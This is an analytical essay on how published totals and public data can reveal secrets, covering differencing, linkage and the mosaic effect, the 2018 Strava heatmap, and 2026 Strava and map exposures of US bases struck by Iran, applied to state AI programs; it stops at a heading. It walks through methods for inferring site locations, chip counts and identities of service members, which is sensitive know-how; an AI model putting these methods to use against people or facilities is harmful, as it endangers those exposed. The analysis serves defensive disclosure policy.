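# Public aggregate data that exposed military secrets, and what it implies for disclosures by state AI programs

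## How harmless public facts can add up to a secret

Governments often have to account publicly for programs they keep secret. A common compromise is to publish totals, such as a program's yearly spending, staff numbers and electricity use, which don't show any single site, person or purchase. But an outsider can sometimes deduce what the government meant to hide by working backwards from the totals or combining them with other public information. The best-known examples are military. In 2018 a fitness company's map of its users' exercise revealed military bases, and in 1979 the US government went to court over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.

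The same problem arises for a state AI program, meaning a frontier AI project that a government runs, owns or directs, wholly or partly in secret. Even if the government publishes only totals to show its citizens how large the program is and how it conducts itself, a foreign intelligence service might be able to work out the secrets from them. Governments already treat such secrets as worth protecting. In June 2026, a US presidential memo told agencies to protect the most advanced AI models and the computing sites that run them against rival states (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026).

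### Aggregate data, compilations and auxiliary data

Aggregate data are totals, averages, counts or maps made by combining many individual records. A compilation is a collection of separately public facts that may reveal more together than any one of them does. *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the Obama administration's rules for classifying national security information, defines it as "an aggregation of preexisting unclassified items of information". To find a secret, an observer tries to separate the records that a publisher has merged into aggregate data, or to put together the scattered facts that form a compilation.

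An observer usually needs auxiliary data, which is information they already have and combine with a release to learn something new. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, gives the example of a sibling or co-worker who may know roughly when someone watched a few films. For a secret program, the auxiliary data might be satellite photographs, building permits, job advertisements or the program's own report from the year before.

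A table that is safe when published can later become unsafe, because the publisher doesn't control most of the other information it could be combined with. In *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells US agencies to consider what a data set could reveal in combination with other agencies' releases and anything else in the public domain. A 2013 memorandum called this danger the "mosaic effect", and the definition preserved in InterPARES Trust's *OMB M-13-13* covers threats to security as well as privacy. For personal data, OMB adds that the risk can change over time, so agencies must reassess it before each new release.

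Quist (1991), who worked in the US nuclear complex, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* that harmless facts seem to add up to a secret mostly because someone has misjudged which facts are harmless. If a secret photograph is cut into puzzle pieces that together show the picture, at least one piece needed protection, and whoever cleared them all made an error. Classifying the finished collection does not help, because an adversary can collect the same pieces. The Obama administration, by contrast, let officials classify a compilation if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that is itself worth classifying and that the separate items do not show.

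Quist's logic is hard to fault when one office holds every piece of information. It seems weaker for a program when a power company or satellite operator holds some of the pieces, because the program cannot classify those. Which of the program's own pieces proves important also depends on what others publish later.

Quist also reproduces a 1959 bulletin from the Atomic Energy Commission, then in charge of US nuclear work, that describes two ways unclassified data can reveal a secret. The first is association, in which a harmless technical figure becomes sensitive once a reader can connect it to a particular program. The second is quantity. A single shipping record may show so little material that nobody protects it, but enough records together can reveal a total or production rate that matters a great deal.

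### Leaks, accidental releases and inferences

Secrets can get out in three different ways, though people call almost any such case a leak. In a leak, someone who holds a secret discloses it. The executive order's term is "unauthorized disclosure", meaning a communication or physical transfer of classified information to someone without the authority to receive it. In an accidental release, an office publishes a secret document by mistake, such as by uploading the wrong file. In an inference, an observer works out an unpublished secret from material that others published on purpose.

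*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) makes a similar distinction for computer systems. Someone can get sensitive data directly, through deliberate exposure or human error, or infer it, for instance by correlating a database's answers with information they already have.

The danger peculiar to published totals is that observers can infer secrets from them. This is hard to defend against because the program may never learn that it happened. After a leak, security officers can look for a culprit, and after an accidental release they can sometimes withdraw the document. But an inference is usually less certain than a stolen document, since it rests on assumptions that the observer may be unable to check. Leaks and inference can also combine, as when a stolen file supplies the auxiliary data needed to infer a secret from an otherwise harmless table.

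### Six routes to a secret

Contrast is inference from activity that stands out because there is almost none around it. A hundred people jogging in circles in an empty desert suggest a base, whereas the same number jogging in a city would not stand out.

Linkage means matching records from different sources about the same person, place or event. Dwork and colleagues describe how strangers have put names to supposedly anonymous records by comparing them with public voter rolls. Similarly, the description "Site C, opened in March" in a program's annual report might match exactly one building permit.

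Differencing means subtracting one published total from another to recover the part in which they differ. OpenDP's *Differencing Attack*, a tutorial from an open-source privacy project, describes it as one of the simplest possible attacks and uses one Californian's income as the target. Anyone who knows a group's total income with and without one member can calculate that member's income.

Sometimes a single published figure is enough to calculate a hidden one, because a known law of physics, engineering or mathematics connects the two. For example, nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat, so an engineer who learns how much heat a data center's cooling system removes can estimate how much power its machines draw.

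Outsiders may have the correct answer for years among several wrong ones, with no way to tell which is right until a government officially confirms it. *United States v. Husayn, aka Zubaydah, et al* (2022) concerned a CIA interrogation site whose location was already public, as SCOTUSblog pointed out. The Supreme Court still accepted that confirming Poland as the location posed a reasonable danger of harm to national security.

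A telling omission is a gap, deletion or blur that shows where something is being hidden. Sometimes readers can also work out what was omitted. If a government publishes national electricity use and the figure for every region except one, a reader can find the missing figure by subtracting the published regional figures from the national total.

### A worked example of differencing

A hypothetical program reports using 900 megawatts of electricity across five sites. Months later, it announces that one of them, which it names, has closed. Its next report gives a total of 700 megawatts.

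The difference between the two totals is 900 − 700 = 200, so the closed site apparently used 200 megawatts. Both totals were accurate, and the program never published a figure for any single site. Without the announcement, an observer would know that the total had fallen by 200 megawatts but not which site had used them. An engineer could also estimate the number of AI chips at the site. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs 2 kilowatts (also an invented figure), the site could have run about 100,000 chips.

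The observer's estimate assumes that power use at the other four sites did not change. If their combined use grew by *g* megawatts between the two reports, the closed site used 200 + *g* megawatts. Suppose the program closed a 400-megawatt site and moved half of its machines to the other four. The published totals would still be 900 and 700, but the estimate would be half the true figure. The observer also has to assume that both reports measure the same thing, since one might give the capacity of the power connection and the other average use. If the program rounds its totals to the nearest hundred, the real difference could be anything from about 100 to 300 megawatts.

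The observer learns less about the remaining four sites. Together they use 700 megawatts, but they could be four sites using 175 each, or one using 640 and three using 20. This uncertainty protects the sites only as long as the observer has no other figures. If a utility's filing revealed one site's use, the observer could subtract it from 700 to get the total for the other three.

A rule against publishing figures for small groups would not have helped here. If the program refused to release totals covering fewer than four sites, it could still release one total for five sites and another for four of those five. Subtracting one from the other would give the figure for the remaining site. Shirey describes the general method in the glossary. An attacker pads a small group with extra records until it is large enough to query, then removes their effect. Shirey concludes that none of the various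 defenses, including rounding, is totally effective.

Publishing more totals can reveal more. Five exact totals for five sites, if they cover suitably different combinations of the sites, are enough to work out the figure for each site by school algebra. Approximate totals can also reveal most of the hidden values if enough of them are published, according to a theorem that Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 and Dwork and colleagues set out. Suppose there are 1,000 records, each with a hidden yes or no, and a publisher releases the number of yeses in every possible subgroup, always correct to within 10. An observer can try every pattern of yeses and noes and keep one that fits all the published numbers to within 10. That pattern will be wrong on at most 40 records, whatever the true answers are.

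The proof starts with the subgroup of all the true yeses. The real pattern and the observer's pattern are both within one point of the published figure for that subgroup, so they differ there by at most two points, or 20 records. The same argument applies to the true noes, which adds at most another 20.

Nobody publishes totals for every possible subgroup, but later researchers found attacks that need only about as many totals as there are records, provided that the errors are small compared with one over the square root of the number of records (about three percentage points for 1,000 records). A program that releases two or three figures a year publishes far too few for such an attack. One that publishes quarterly tables by region, purpose and type of hardware could release enough sooner than its officials expect.

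### Location, method and timeline

An observer might want to learn the program's location, method or timeline. Location covers where its data centers, staff and suppliers are, which a rival could use for spying, sabotage or attack. Method covers its model designs, training techniques and choice of chips. Timeline covers how far along the program is and when it is likely to reach the next stage, which would help a rival decide how hard to race.

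Different totals could expose different secrets. Electricity use by region mostly gives clues about location, and a breakdown of spending between chips, data and staff gives some clues about method. Pretraining loss would be informative about the timeline. It measures how badly a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better, so a series of such figures would show the program's progress.

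These secrets also matter for different lengths of time. A timeline soon goes out of date, but a data center stays where it is for decades, and a rival who learns a method will continue to know it. Whether a program's totals are safe to publish therefore depends on which secret they could reveal and how long that secret has to be kept.

An observer who suspects a particular building can also use aggregate data to test whether it belongs to the program. Dwork and colleagues call this kind of test tracing and give a medical example. In 2008 researchers showed that they could tell whether someone had taken part in a genetic study by using the study's average statistics, that person's DNA and figures for the general population. In response, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, changed their rules on access to such statistics. For an AI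 program, the observer might check whether the published electricity total rises and falls with the suspected building's power use.

### Four questions to ask of each case

It is impossible to tell whether a different kind of release would have been safer without knowing which route, or more often which combination of routes, the inference used and what auxiliary data it needed.

The fair way to judge what a release revealed about a secret program is to compare it with what a competent foreign intelligence service could have found out without it. Dwork and colleagues make a similar comparison for personal privacy. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, readers learn something about every smoker, but they would have learned it whether or not any particular smoker took part, so the study has not breached that person's privacy. For a secret program, the comparison is hard to establish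 from outside because intelligence services seldom publish what they knew and when.

Officials who classify information under the executive order must be able to identify or describe the damage they expect from its disclosure, but this is a prediction. Evidence of actual harm, meaning an attack, a copied design or a changed plan that someone can trace to the inference, is much rarer. Its absence is weak reassurance, because the victim may never find out what gave the secret away.

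When public data exposes a secret, governments can withdraw the data, blur it, change their own people's habits, prosecute whoever compiled it or do nothing. Some withhold harmless facts in advance, on the mosaic argument that any one of them might complete a damaging picture. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the underlying idea uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but it is usually used as an argument in disputes over secrecy. Doing nothing is sometimes a better choice than it looks, because a government that demands the removal of a map or article tells every observer that the material is worth a second look.

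## The 2018 Strava heatmap

Strava is a San Francisco company whose app lets runners, cyclists and swimmers record their workouts by GPS and compare their times with other people's. On November 1, 2017, it published a new version of its Global Heatmap, a world map of where its users exercise. According to Strava's figures, reported by road.cc (2017), the map drew on over a billion activities by more than 10 million people, which came to 3 trillion GPS points. The map showed routes as glowing lines on a dark background, with brighter lines for more heavily used routes, and it didn't name any users. About twelve weeks later, a student noticed that some of the lines ran around military bases.

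### How Strava made the map

*Blind maps and blue dots* (Grootens, 2020), a doctoral thesis on digital maps, explains how Strava made the heatmap, using a post on the company's engineering blog. Strava started with about two years of its users' public activities. The app shared data by default, so people who never changed their settings appeared on the map. Strava then removed activities that were too fast to be exercise, probably car or plane journeys, and those that stayed in one place, such as gym sessions.

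Next, Strava shifted the remaining points at random by up to two meters. It did this for appearance, to make busy footpaths look wider and to compensate for phones that wrongly snap a runner's position to the nearest road. Statisticians sometimes add similar noise to protect privacy, but a two-meter shift does nothing to hide a perimeter track several hundred meters long.

The software then divided the world into square tiles, 30 million at the closest zoom level, and drew the tracks in each one. This in effect counted how often people had passed through each pixel.

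The last step was to turn the counts into brightness, and here Strava scaled each place against its own neighborhood. It used a method from photo editing called histogram equalization, which ranks the pixels in an image and spreads them evenly from dark to light. In the textbook version, leaving out pixels that nobody crossed, the brightness of a pixel with count *c* is:

brightness = (pixels in the tile with counts from 1 to *c*) ÷ (all pixels in the tile with a count of at least 1)

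For example, a path that people have used 20 times (the numbers here are invented) gets a brightness of 0.1 and almost disappears in a city tile where 90% of the used pixels have higher counts. In a desert tile where 20 is the highest count, the same path gets a brightness of 1, as bright as the busiest street in London. Grootens notes that the map was therefore accurate within a tile but not across the world, and that Strava admitted this. The company had a good reason for setting brightness separately for each tile, since otherwise only the most popular places would have shown up.

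Grootens also writes that Strava filtered out activities with little heat so that neighboring tiles would join smoothly. Many little-used paths still remained on the map. Singletracks' *What's New*, written for mountain bikers, welcomed the faint lines that now appeared even on quiet trails. Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018), a guide by open-source investigators, pointed out that the map could also show a single soldier's patrol path.

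Because brightness was relative, it was a poor guide to numbers. A bright loop in the desert could come from a hundred soldiers or from one soldier who ran it a hundred times. DFRLab's *Data and Defense* (2018) suggested that the intensity of the lines, together with workouts that users had uploaded, could help estimate how many people served at a base, but an estimate from the lines alone seems doubtful.

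### What Ruser and others found

Nathan Ruser, a 20-year-old Australian studying international security, came across the map on a mapping blog. *US soldiers revealing sensitive information by jogging* (Sly, 2018) reports that Ruser's father remarked that it showed "where rich white people are", and Ruser wondered whether it would also show US soldiers. Syria was dark except for scattered bright spots. On January 27, 2018, Ruser began posting pictures of the spots on Twitter.

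*The Strava Heat Map and the End of Secrets* (Hsu, 2018) reports that the first posts picked out probable US forward bases in Afghanistan, Turkish patrols in Syria and a possible guard patrol in the Russian area of Syria. Other people soon added a French base in Niger and an Italian one in Djibouti. They compared bright spots with Google Maps and old news reports, so they relied on linkage with other sources as well as contrast in the heatmap. SBS's *Australian analyst discovers exercise app reveals details of US military sites* named the large bases of Taji, Qayyarah, Speicher and Al-Asad in Iraq.

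The map also showed how people moved within and between the bases. At Tanf, a US outpost in the Syrian desert, Sly describes a bright oblong where soldiers probably jogged or patrolled around the perimeter. In Afghanistan, lines joined one base to the next along what seemed to be supply routes. At Russia's main air base in Syria, DFRLab found that most of the movement was in one corner. Ruser argued in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Militaries Race to Cover their Tracks in Light of Strava Scandal* that an attacker could choose the best targets by seeing which buildings had the most people in and around them.

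But the map combined activity from 2015 to September 2017 without showing when any of it happened, so nobody could use it to follow a patrol in real time, as Hsu points out. A bright line leading out of a base could come from patrols, convoys or a popular Sunday run.

### Why contrast worked in Syria and failed in Europe

In most of Europe and the United States, so many people used fitness trackers that soldiers' tracks disappeared among everyone else's. When DFRLab looked at the Pentagon, for example, it found mostly the highways and paths around the building. If 50 soldiers and 50,000 civilians in a European city used the app and all ran equally often, about one track in a thousand would be a soldier's, and an anonymous line would give no hint of which one. If the same 50 soldiers were in a part of Syria where the only other users were five aid workers, ten out of eleven tracks would be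 military.

However, a crowded city does not hide the layout of a publicly known base. Ruser's example is the main US Army base in Seoul. Civilians could not freely enter it, so anyone running inside the fence almost certainly belonged there. The known boundary let observers distinguish military activity from civilian activity, as the empty desert did in Syria.

A bright spot in a dark area of the map shows people using the app where their neighbors do not, but those people need not be soldiers. Tobias Schneider, a security analyst whom Sly interviewed, warned that many bright spots might be aid agencies, UN facilities or other countries' bases. Bellingcat traced one Syrian hot spot to an oil well near a gas pipeline. A suspicious geometric pattern in the Nevada desert came from the Burning Man festival. A bright patch in the Atlantic, at zero degrees latitude and longitude, presumably appeared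 because someone had entered false coordinates.

The method also misses people who don't use the app, so a dark area on the map is not necessarily empty. Thousands of Russian soldiers had passed through the Kuzminsky firing range near Ukraine, but Bellingcat found hardly any activity there. Schneider noticed that Iranian forces in Syria did not show up either, because they had no trackers or had switched them off.

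A published table of electricity use by county could reveal a state AI program's data center in much the same way. The data center's electricity use might be obvious in a farming county but unnoticeable in an industrial one.

### Were any of the bases really secret?

Reports disagree about whether the map revealed sites that were not already public knowledge. SBS wrote that it showed only publicly known bases. Sly wrote that most locations were public but that the map also showed unknown and potentially sensitive sites. Ruser claimed that it exposed detailed layouts of bases whose existence the US government had never publicly admitted.

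These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a government can refuse to acknowledge a base that local people all know about. Bellingcat thought most of the finds were open secrets of this kind, since local reporters had already written about most or all of them. The table sorts some of the better-described cases by what people knew beforehand.

| Status before the map | Site | What the map added | Described by |
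|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Tanf, Syria, which the Pentagon had acknowledged | A regular route, probably around the perimeter | Sly |
| Known to local reporters | Missile command headquarters in Taiwan | Possible patrol routes | Bellingcat |
| Known to specialists | Patriot missile site in Aden, Yemen, which an analyst had reported a year earlier | The only noticeable activity in the city | Bellingcat |
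| Suspected by specialists | Possible US base near a dam in northern Syria | Regular runs along the dam | Sly |
| Apparently new | Building complex in Vladikavkaz, Russia, with no military label on the maps | Running patterns typical of soldiers | DFRLab |

The evidence is weakest for the last row. DFRLab called the Vladikavkaz complex a potential military site and suggested checking it against satellite images, but did not report confirming it. The American sites most likely to have been secret are probably in northeast Syria, where Sly says the United States kept a network of mostly unpublicized bases. People living nearby and the Syrian, Russian and Iranian governments may still have known about them.

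The locations were probably of little use to an intelligence service with its own satellites. In RUSI's *Fitness tracking app gives away military base locations* (2018), Ewan Lawson of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, called the map confirmatory because commercial satellites had already photographed such places. But a satellite photograph shows buildings and roads, and learning which of these people use every day takes many photographs. AFP's *Exercise tracking app reveals details of military sites* (2018) noted that routes outside the bases could also help someone plan an ambush or a roadside bombing. Insurgents therefore stood to gain most, because they could not watch a base from above and would have had to risk sending someone to look.

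No one showed at the time that anyone had used the heatmap to cause harm. Hsu found no evidence that a country or militant group had done so, and Colonel Robert Manning, a Pentagon spokesman, was not aware of any compromise, according to a Washington Post article that the Press Herald carried. Such harm was possible, though. Hsu recounts that in 2007 Iraqi insurgents used location-tagged photographs from social media to find and destroy four US helicopters in a mortar attack. The question of harm came up again in 2026, when Iran struck US bases.

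### From an anonymous map to named soldiers

The heatmap had no names on it, but other parts of Strava's service did. Users can mark a stretch of a route as a "segment", and Strava keeps a public leaderboard of who has covered it and how fast. Within two days of Ruser's first post, people were using these leaderboards to identify users whose routes appeared on the heatmap.

To identify people at a base, someone would first find a bright route there on the heatmap, then look for a segment along it or create one, which anyone could do. The segment's leaderboard listed names and times, and each name could lead to a profile. Trajectory Magazine's *Fitness Tracking & Privacy* reported that the Guardian identified 50 service members outside an Afghan airfield. American runners at one base in Iraq had named their usual route "Base Perimeter", according to the Press Herald. One Strava user combined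 the map with Google to identify a US Army major and the major's running route in Afghanistan.

Strava profiles could reveal details of users' personal lives. DFRLab traced a segment inside military facilities in Sevastopol, Crimea, to a user called Igor, whose page showed family photographs, jogging routes and a list of friends who might serve there too. Paul Dietrich, a researcher and activist, said on Twitter that he had used data from Strava's website to track a French soldier from an overseas deployment back home.

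Tracking a person in this way could also uncover a base that the heatmap had not revealed. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies nuclear proliferation, described how Chinese analysts could pick out a Taiwanese soldier who exercised at a known missile base, then follow the soldier's workouts to the next posting. In Hsu's account, this was a hypothetical scenario, and nobody claimed to have found a missile base this way.

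Some of the identifications were weaker than they sounded. Schneider compiled the names of 573 people who jogged around the parking lot at the headquarters of British intelligence and thought it highly likely that they worked there. But many people in Britain use Strava, and a leaderboard doesn't show whether outsiders can run there too. In Mogadishu, the capital of Somalia, far fewer people used Strava, so individuals were easier to tell apart. Nathaniel Raymond of Harvard and colleagues identified eight foreigners who worked there for aid agencies and the UN, along with their daily routines.

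### Strava's defense

Strava first responded that users should check their privacy settings. It pointed out that the heatmap excluded anyone who had opted out (*Pentagon probes fitness-app use after map shows sensitive sites*, 2018), and said that the map contained only aggregated and anonymized data. James Quarles, the chief executive, later told Reuters that people record activities expressly to analyze or share them, so Strava had not expected them to share anything sensitive (interview summarized by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association).

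Users could opt out, but the option was easy to miss. *Strava Fitness App's Global Heatmap Reveals Sensitive Locations* (University of Hawaii–West Oahu, 2018) notes that a setting called "Private By Default" was itself off by default. In a letter to Quarles, US senators Chris Coons and Jeff Flake complained that many customers were confused by the opt-outs or unaware of what the app tracked (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Sens. Coons, Flake press Strava CEO on privacy, data-security failures*, 2018). Lynette Nusbacher, a military historian, instead told Hsu that soldiers who needed better training had turned a useful service into a vulnerability.

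Even a perfectly clear opt-out would have been the wrong way to protect a base, because each soldier chose individually but the base's secrecy depended on all of them. Suppose 50 people at an outpost use the app and each has a 95% chance of opting out, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 opt out is 0.95^50, or about 8%. That leaves about a 92% chance that at least one person's runs stay on the map, and one person's runs may be enough to reveal the perimeter even if everyone else opts out.

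Anonymity had a similar flaw. It is meant to hide which person a record belongs to, but the secret at an outpost was that anyone was there at all. If Strava had shut down the leaderboards and made it impossible to connect a line with a runner, the outposts in Syria would have been just as bright on the map. Anonymizing the members of a group does not hide the group. The senators' letter mostly missed this. It correctly argued that outsiders could cross-reference the map to identify individual users, but the map would have been a security problem even if they could not.

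The map did not fully protect individuals either. In *Heat Marks the Spot*, Childs, Nolting and Das (2023) tested whether it revealed people's home addresses. They took 491,463 screenshots of the heatmap in Arkansas, Ohio and North Carolina, digitally removed the roads, and looked for heat that led to a house, which yielded 143,799 possible homes. They then compared these with the addresses of 11,165 Strava users they had matched to voter records. About 32% of these users, and 37.5% of those with at least an average number of activities, lived within 100 meters of one of these possible homes.

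Some of those matches must be luck, since a house 100 meters away may well be a neighbor's. When the researchers checked 20 matches by hand, 17 had a clear mark on the map, one user lived near a trail, one had a neighbor whose activity made the heat, and one had too little heat for a person to see. Still, the attack worked best on very active users in places with few others, and soldiers at a remote outpost often fit that description.

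### What Strava and the Pentagon changed

In February 2018 Strava moved the heatmap opt-out to the first page of its privacy settings, as Engadget's *Strava simplified how to opt out of its heat map data collection* (2018) reported. In March it began requiring people to log in to see street-level detail, and it kept places with little activity dark until several users had posted from them. It also began rebuilding the map every month to remove activities that users had since made private. OODA Loop, a security news site, noted that Strava did not say how many users counted as "several".

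The login was a small obstacle, because a foreign spy could register for a free account. The minimum number of users was a better idea, but it hides a soldier who runs alone, not a base where 50 people jog the same loop. The more people use a secret site, the more easily it meets the minimum and appears on the map. The rule may not have protected individuals well either, since Childs and colleagues could still make out the heat from single users five years later. They urged Strava to enforce a minimum number of users per path.

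Rebuilding the map every month let it reflect users' changed minds about sharing their data, but it also created a risk. Anyone who had saved the previous month's map could compare it with the new one and look for a base that had just appeared, which is a rough form of differencing.

Ruser wrote that Strava had also made some effort to remove data from sensitive areas such as Syria and Iraq. The Pentagon does not seem to have asked for this at first, since Manning knew of no request to take the map down and no contact with the company. Instead, it looked at how its own personnel used fitness trackers, a habit it had encouraged by handing out 2,500 Fitbits in 2013 to fight obesity. Stewart (2018) reported in *Pentagon reviewing security after fitness apps show locations* that Defense Secretary Jim Mattis had ordered a review covering smartphones as well as fitness trackers.

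As a result, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed an order on August 3, 2018, titled *Use of Geolocation-Capable Devices, Applications, and Services*. It immediately prohibited Department of Defense personnel from using "geolocation features and functionality" on both personal and government devices, apps, and services in designated operational areas, which broadly means where troops are deployed. The order still allowed the devices themselves, so a soldier in Afghanistan could count steps on a fitness watch as long as its location functions were off.

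Regional commanders, or people they designated, could make exceptions. They could allow geolocation on personal devices only after carrying out a full security survey based on the threats in the area, and on government devices if the mission needed it, taking the risks into account. The order set no general ban elsewhere, including on bases in the United States. It told the heads of the department's components to consider the risks and commanders to provide training suited to local conditions, and said they should grade places and operations by sensitivity.

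This rule dealt with the weakness in Strava's opt-out because it applied to everyone at an outpost. It still relied on every soldier obeying it, and it did not bind allied troops or aid workers. It also had no effect on copies of the 2017 map that people had already saved. Because the strict rule covered only operational areas, a soldier could still post runs under a real name from a base at home until the day of deployment.

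## Public location data and the Iranian strikes on US bases in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at US bases across the Middle East. The two sides had reached a ceasefire by late June, but fighting restarted in July. By mid-August, 18 US service members had died and 696 had been wounded, according to *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava* (Slayton, 2026). Many of the bases Iran attacked had appeared in public Strava workouts, so the war is the best test so far of whether this kind of exposure gets people killed. Public posts could have helped Iran choose a few of its targets, but no one has shown that they did.

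### From anonymous lines to named users

Most of the exposures after the 2018 heatmap involved named users. In 2022 the Israeli research group FakeReporter found that someone had planted fake running segments inside Israeli bases to see who ran there. In October 2024 a newspaper reporter asked Israeli officials about a Strava user called "Kevin D", supposedly from Texas, who had logged 60 fake runs at 30 Israeli bases in four days. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, anyone who posted a run at a place could see the routes and profiles of other people who had exercised there, unless those people had turned on the strictest privacy options.

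A workout is only a file of coordinates and times, so whoever was behind Kevin D did not need to go near Israel. They already knew where the bases were and wanted to find out who worked there, whereas the people who studied the heatmap had started with a bright line and looked for a base.

For its StravaLeaks series, which began in 2024, the French newspaper Le Monde found the public profiles of bodyguards to Presidents Macron, Biden and Putin. Its reporters could sometimes tell from the bodyguards' runs where a president was going to stay. In March 2026 they located the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle from a 36-minute workout that a French naval officer had recorded aboard it (Business Today, *How fitness tracking app Strava gave up location of sensitive aircraft carrier*, 2026). France had already announced that the carrier was going to the Mediterranean, but not exactly where. The run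 showed that it was northwest of Cyprus, about 100 kilometers from the Turkish coast. According to the5krunner's blog post *Strava* (2026), the data went online within minutes of the run, and Le Monde confirmed the position with a satellite image from 90 minutes later that showed the carrier and its escorts.

A carrier moving at 20 knots can be 55 kilometers away after an hour and a half, so an old run is little use for aiming a missile at it. The run is more useful for directing a satellite or drone, because one corner of a sea is much easier to search than the whole. A barracks does not move, so a run from last year still shows where it is.

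The i Paper, a British newspaper, counted 519 people who had shared workouts at British military sites. the5krunner's *Strava Exposes 519 UK Military Personnel at Nuclear Bases* (2026) lists some of the sites, none of which is secret: the nuclear submarine base at Faslane, the command headquarters at Northwood, the missile warning station at Fylingdales, and the overseas bases of Akrotiri in Cyprus and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. A senior source at Northwood told the newspaper that the posts exposed staff and their families to blackmail. Iran had also targeted both overseas bases.

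### The Sky News investigation

In August 2026 Sky News reported that more than 1,300 Strava users had logged workouts at military sites in the area of US Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East. The Sky News data team collected the accounts of people who had publicly posted workouts from bases in several countries. These users had logged thousands of workouts, and most gave their real names, according to *76%跑步轨迹与伊朗轰炸点重合 8年前漏洞暴露美军坐标* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻). The team then examined how the routes changed over time and compared them with the places Iran struck.

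The workouts showed daily routines inside bases and when people left them. 凤凰网's *跑步APP泄露基地机密* (2026), a report from the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix TV, adds that the workouts showed people moving between bases, including some bases that public maps did not mark. Two of Sky's examples nearly link a workout to a strike.

The first is Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. Troops there regularly posted runs, stopped in March and resumed in April, mostly around the barracks. Sky found that 76% of the runs at the base began or ended at one barracks on its eastern side. On July 17 an Iranian attack killed three US soldiers at the base. Red Star News writes that Iran aimed at that barracks, whereas Slayton writes only that Iran targeted the base's housing.

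The 76% is not very surprising, because people usually start a run from where they sleep, so any large barracks with a few keen runners would produce a similar cluster. The dates are more informative, because runs posted in April showed that people still slept in the barracks. A satellite image shows a barracks whether or not it is occupied. The Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) describes how the United States moved personnel in several countries into hotels and less prominent sites during the war. Knowing that a barracks is still occupied helps an attacker who wants to kill soldiers and not only destroy buildings.

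The other example is a contractor who worked for the US Navy in Manama, Bahrain, and regularly ran laps around the base. Iran struck the base in the first hours of the war, and the contractor left. After two days without a workout, the contractor started running laps again, this time on the grounds of the Crowne Plaza hotel in the city center. Six days later, an Iranian missile hit the hotel and injured two Pentagon employees.

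Sky's data team concluded that the workouts were enough to expose people's locations and routines, but Iran had not confirmed using Strava to choose targets.

### Labels on Google Maps

Online maps, like fitness apps, were a public source of detail about the bases. *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran* (Vandermeersch, 2026), a Bellingcat investigation, looked at four of the largest and worst-hit US installations: Camp Buehring and Camp Arifjan in Kuwait, Muwaffaq Salti in Jordan and Al Udeid in Qatar. Google Maps and similar services had dozens of labels for buildings inside bases, such as headquarters, sleeping quarters, gyms and fuel points.

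At Camp Buehring, Google Maps had labels for the main headquarters, a gym and a self-help facility, and Iranian strikes destroyed all three. Vandermeersch checked the headquarters label against a photograph the US military had published of soldiers posing in front of the building. The flagpoles and layout matched the satellite view. Google reviews of the gym indicated when it was busiest.

This is an example of compilation. The satellite view shows where a building is, the label gives its purpose, the military's photograph confirms the label, and the reviews suggest what time of day people use it. No single item seems worth classifying, and the bases were never secret, but together the items would help an attacker choose between two similar buildings.

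However, the overlap between labeled buildings and destroyed ones is weak evidence that Iran used the labels. Bellingcat chose bases that Iran had hit hard, where some labeled buildings would have been destroyed anyway. For example, if a hypothetical base had 200 buildings, 40 of them labeled, and Iran destroyed 20 without looking at the labels, about four of those 20 would still be labeled. Testing whether the labels affected Iran's targeting would require counting the labeled buildings that Iran left alone and the unlabeled ones that it destroyed. The count would also need to compare buildings of the same type, because headquarters and gyms are more likely than storage sheds both to be labeled and to be targeted.

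### Public posts, advertising data and phone networks

People arguing about Iran often confuse three sources of location data. The sources differ in cost, in what they reveal and in how good the evidence is that Iran used them.

| Source | How an outsider gets it | What it shows | Evidence that Iran used it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free public posts | Opens an app or website | Named people's routes, plus photographs and reviews of buildings | Experts' opinions, and a US commander's warning about posts made after strikes |
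| Purchased advertising data | Buys it from a data broker or advertising service | Where a phone has been, under a number instead of a name | Threat reports to Central Command, which did not name Iran, and an anonymous US official's belief |
| Phone-network tracking | Sends location requests to mobile operators | Roughly where a particular phone is now | Blocked requests, some of which a researcher linked to an Iranian operator |

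Advertising data exists because Apple's and Google's software gives each smartphone an advertising ID, a unique number that lets advertisers recognize it. Apps and service providers collect the phone's location, and brokers combine and resell the data, sometimes through long chains of intermediaries (Reuters, *Pentagon says US military personnel are reportedly being targeted using location data*, 2026).

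The US military had known for a decade that someone who bought phone location data could use it to track troops. In a letter to the Pentagon's chief information officer, Wyden (2026), a Democratic senator, and 13 other members of Congress recalled a contractor's briefing from 2016. The contractor had followed phones from the bases of US special operations units to an abandoned cement factory in Syria, reportedly a staging area for US and allied forces. In 2024 a US broker gave journalists a free sample containing 3 billion data points from 11 million devices. They tracked 12,313 devices that seemed to have spent time at or near at least 11 military sites in Germany. The sample did not need to contain names, because a phone's presence inside a base every night is enough to suggest that its owner is stationed there.

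Phone-network tracking abuses SS7, a system that mobile operators use to connect calls to customers roaming abroad. Operators need to request a phone's location to connect these calls, and anyone with legitimate access to the system can send the same request. Data from the Mobile Surveillance Monitor, a research project, showed waves of such requests to Middle Eastern networks before the war and in its first days. Two cybersecurity experts who reviewed the data for the Financial Times thought the requests suggested a coordinated campaign. Gary Miller of Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital surveillance, linked at least some of them to an Iranian operator. The data covers requests that the networks blocked, so it does not show how many others succeeded.

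### The evidence that Iran used location data

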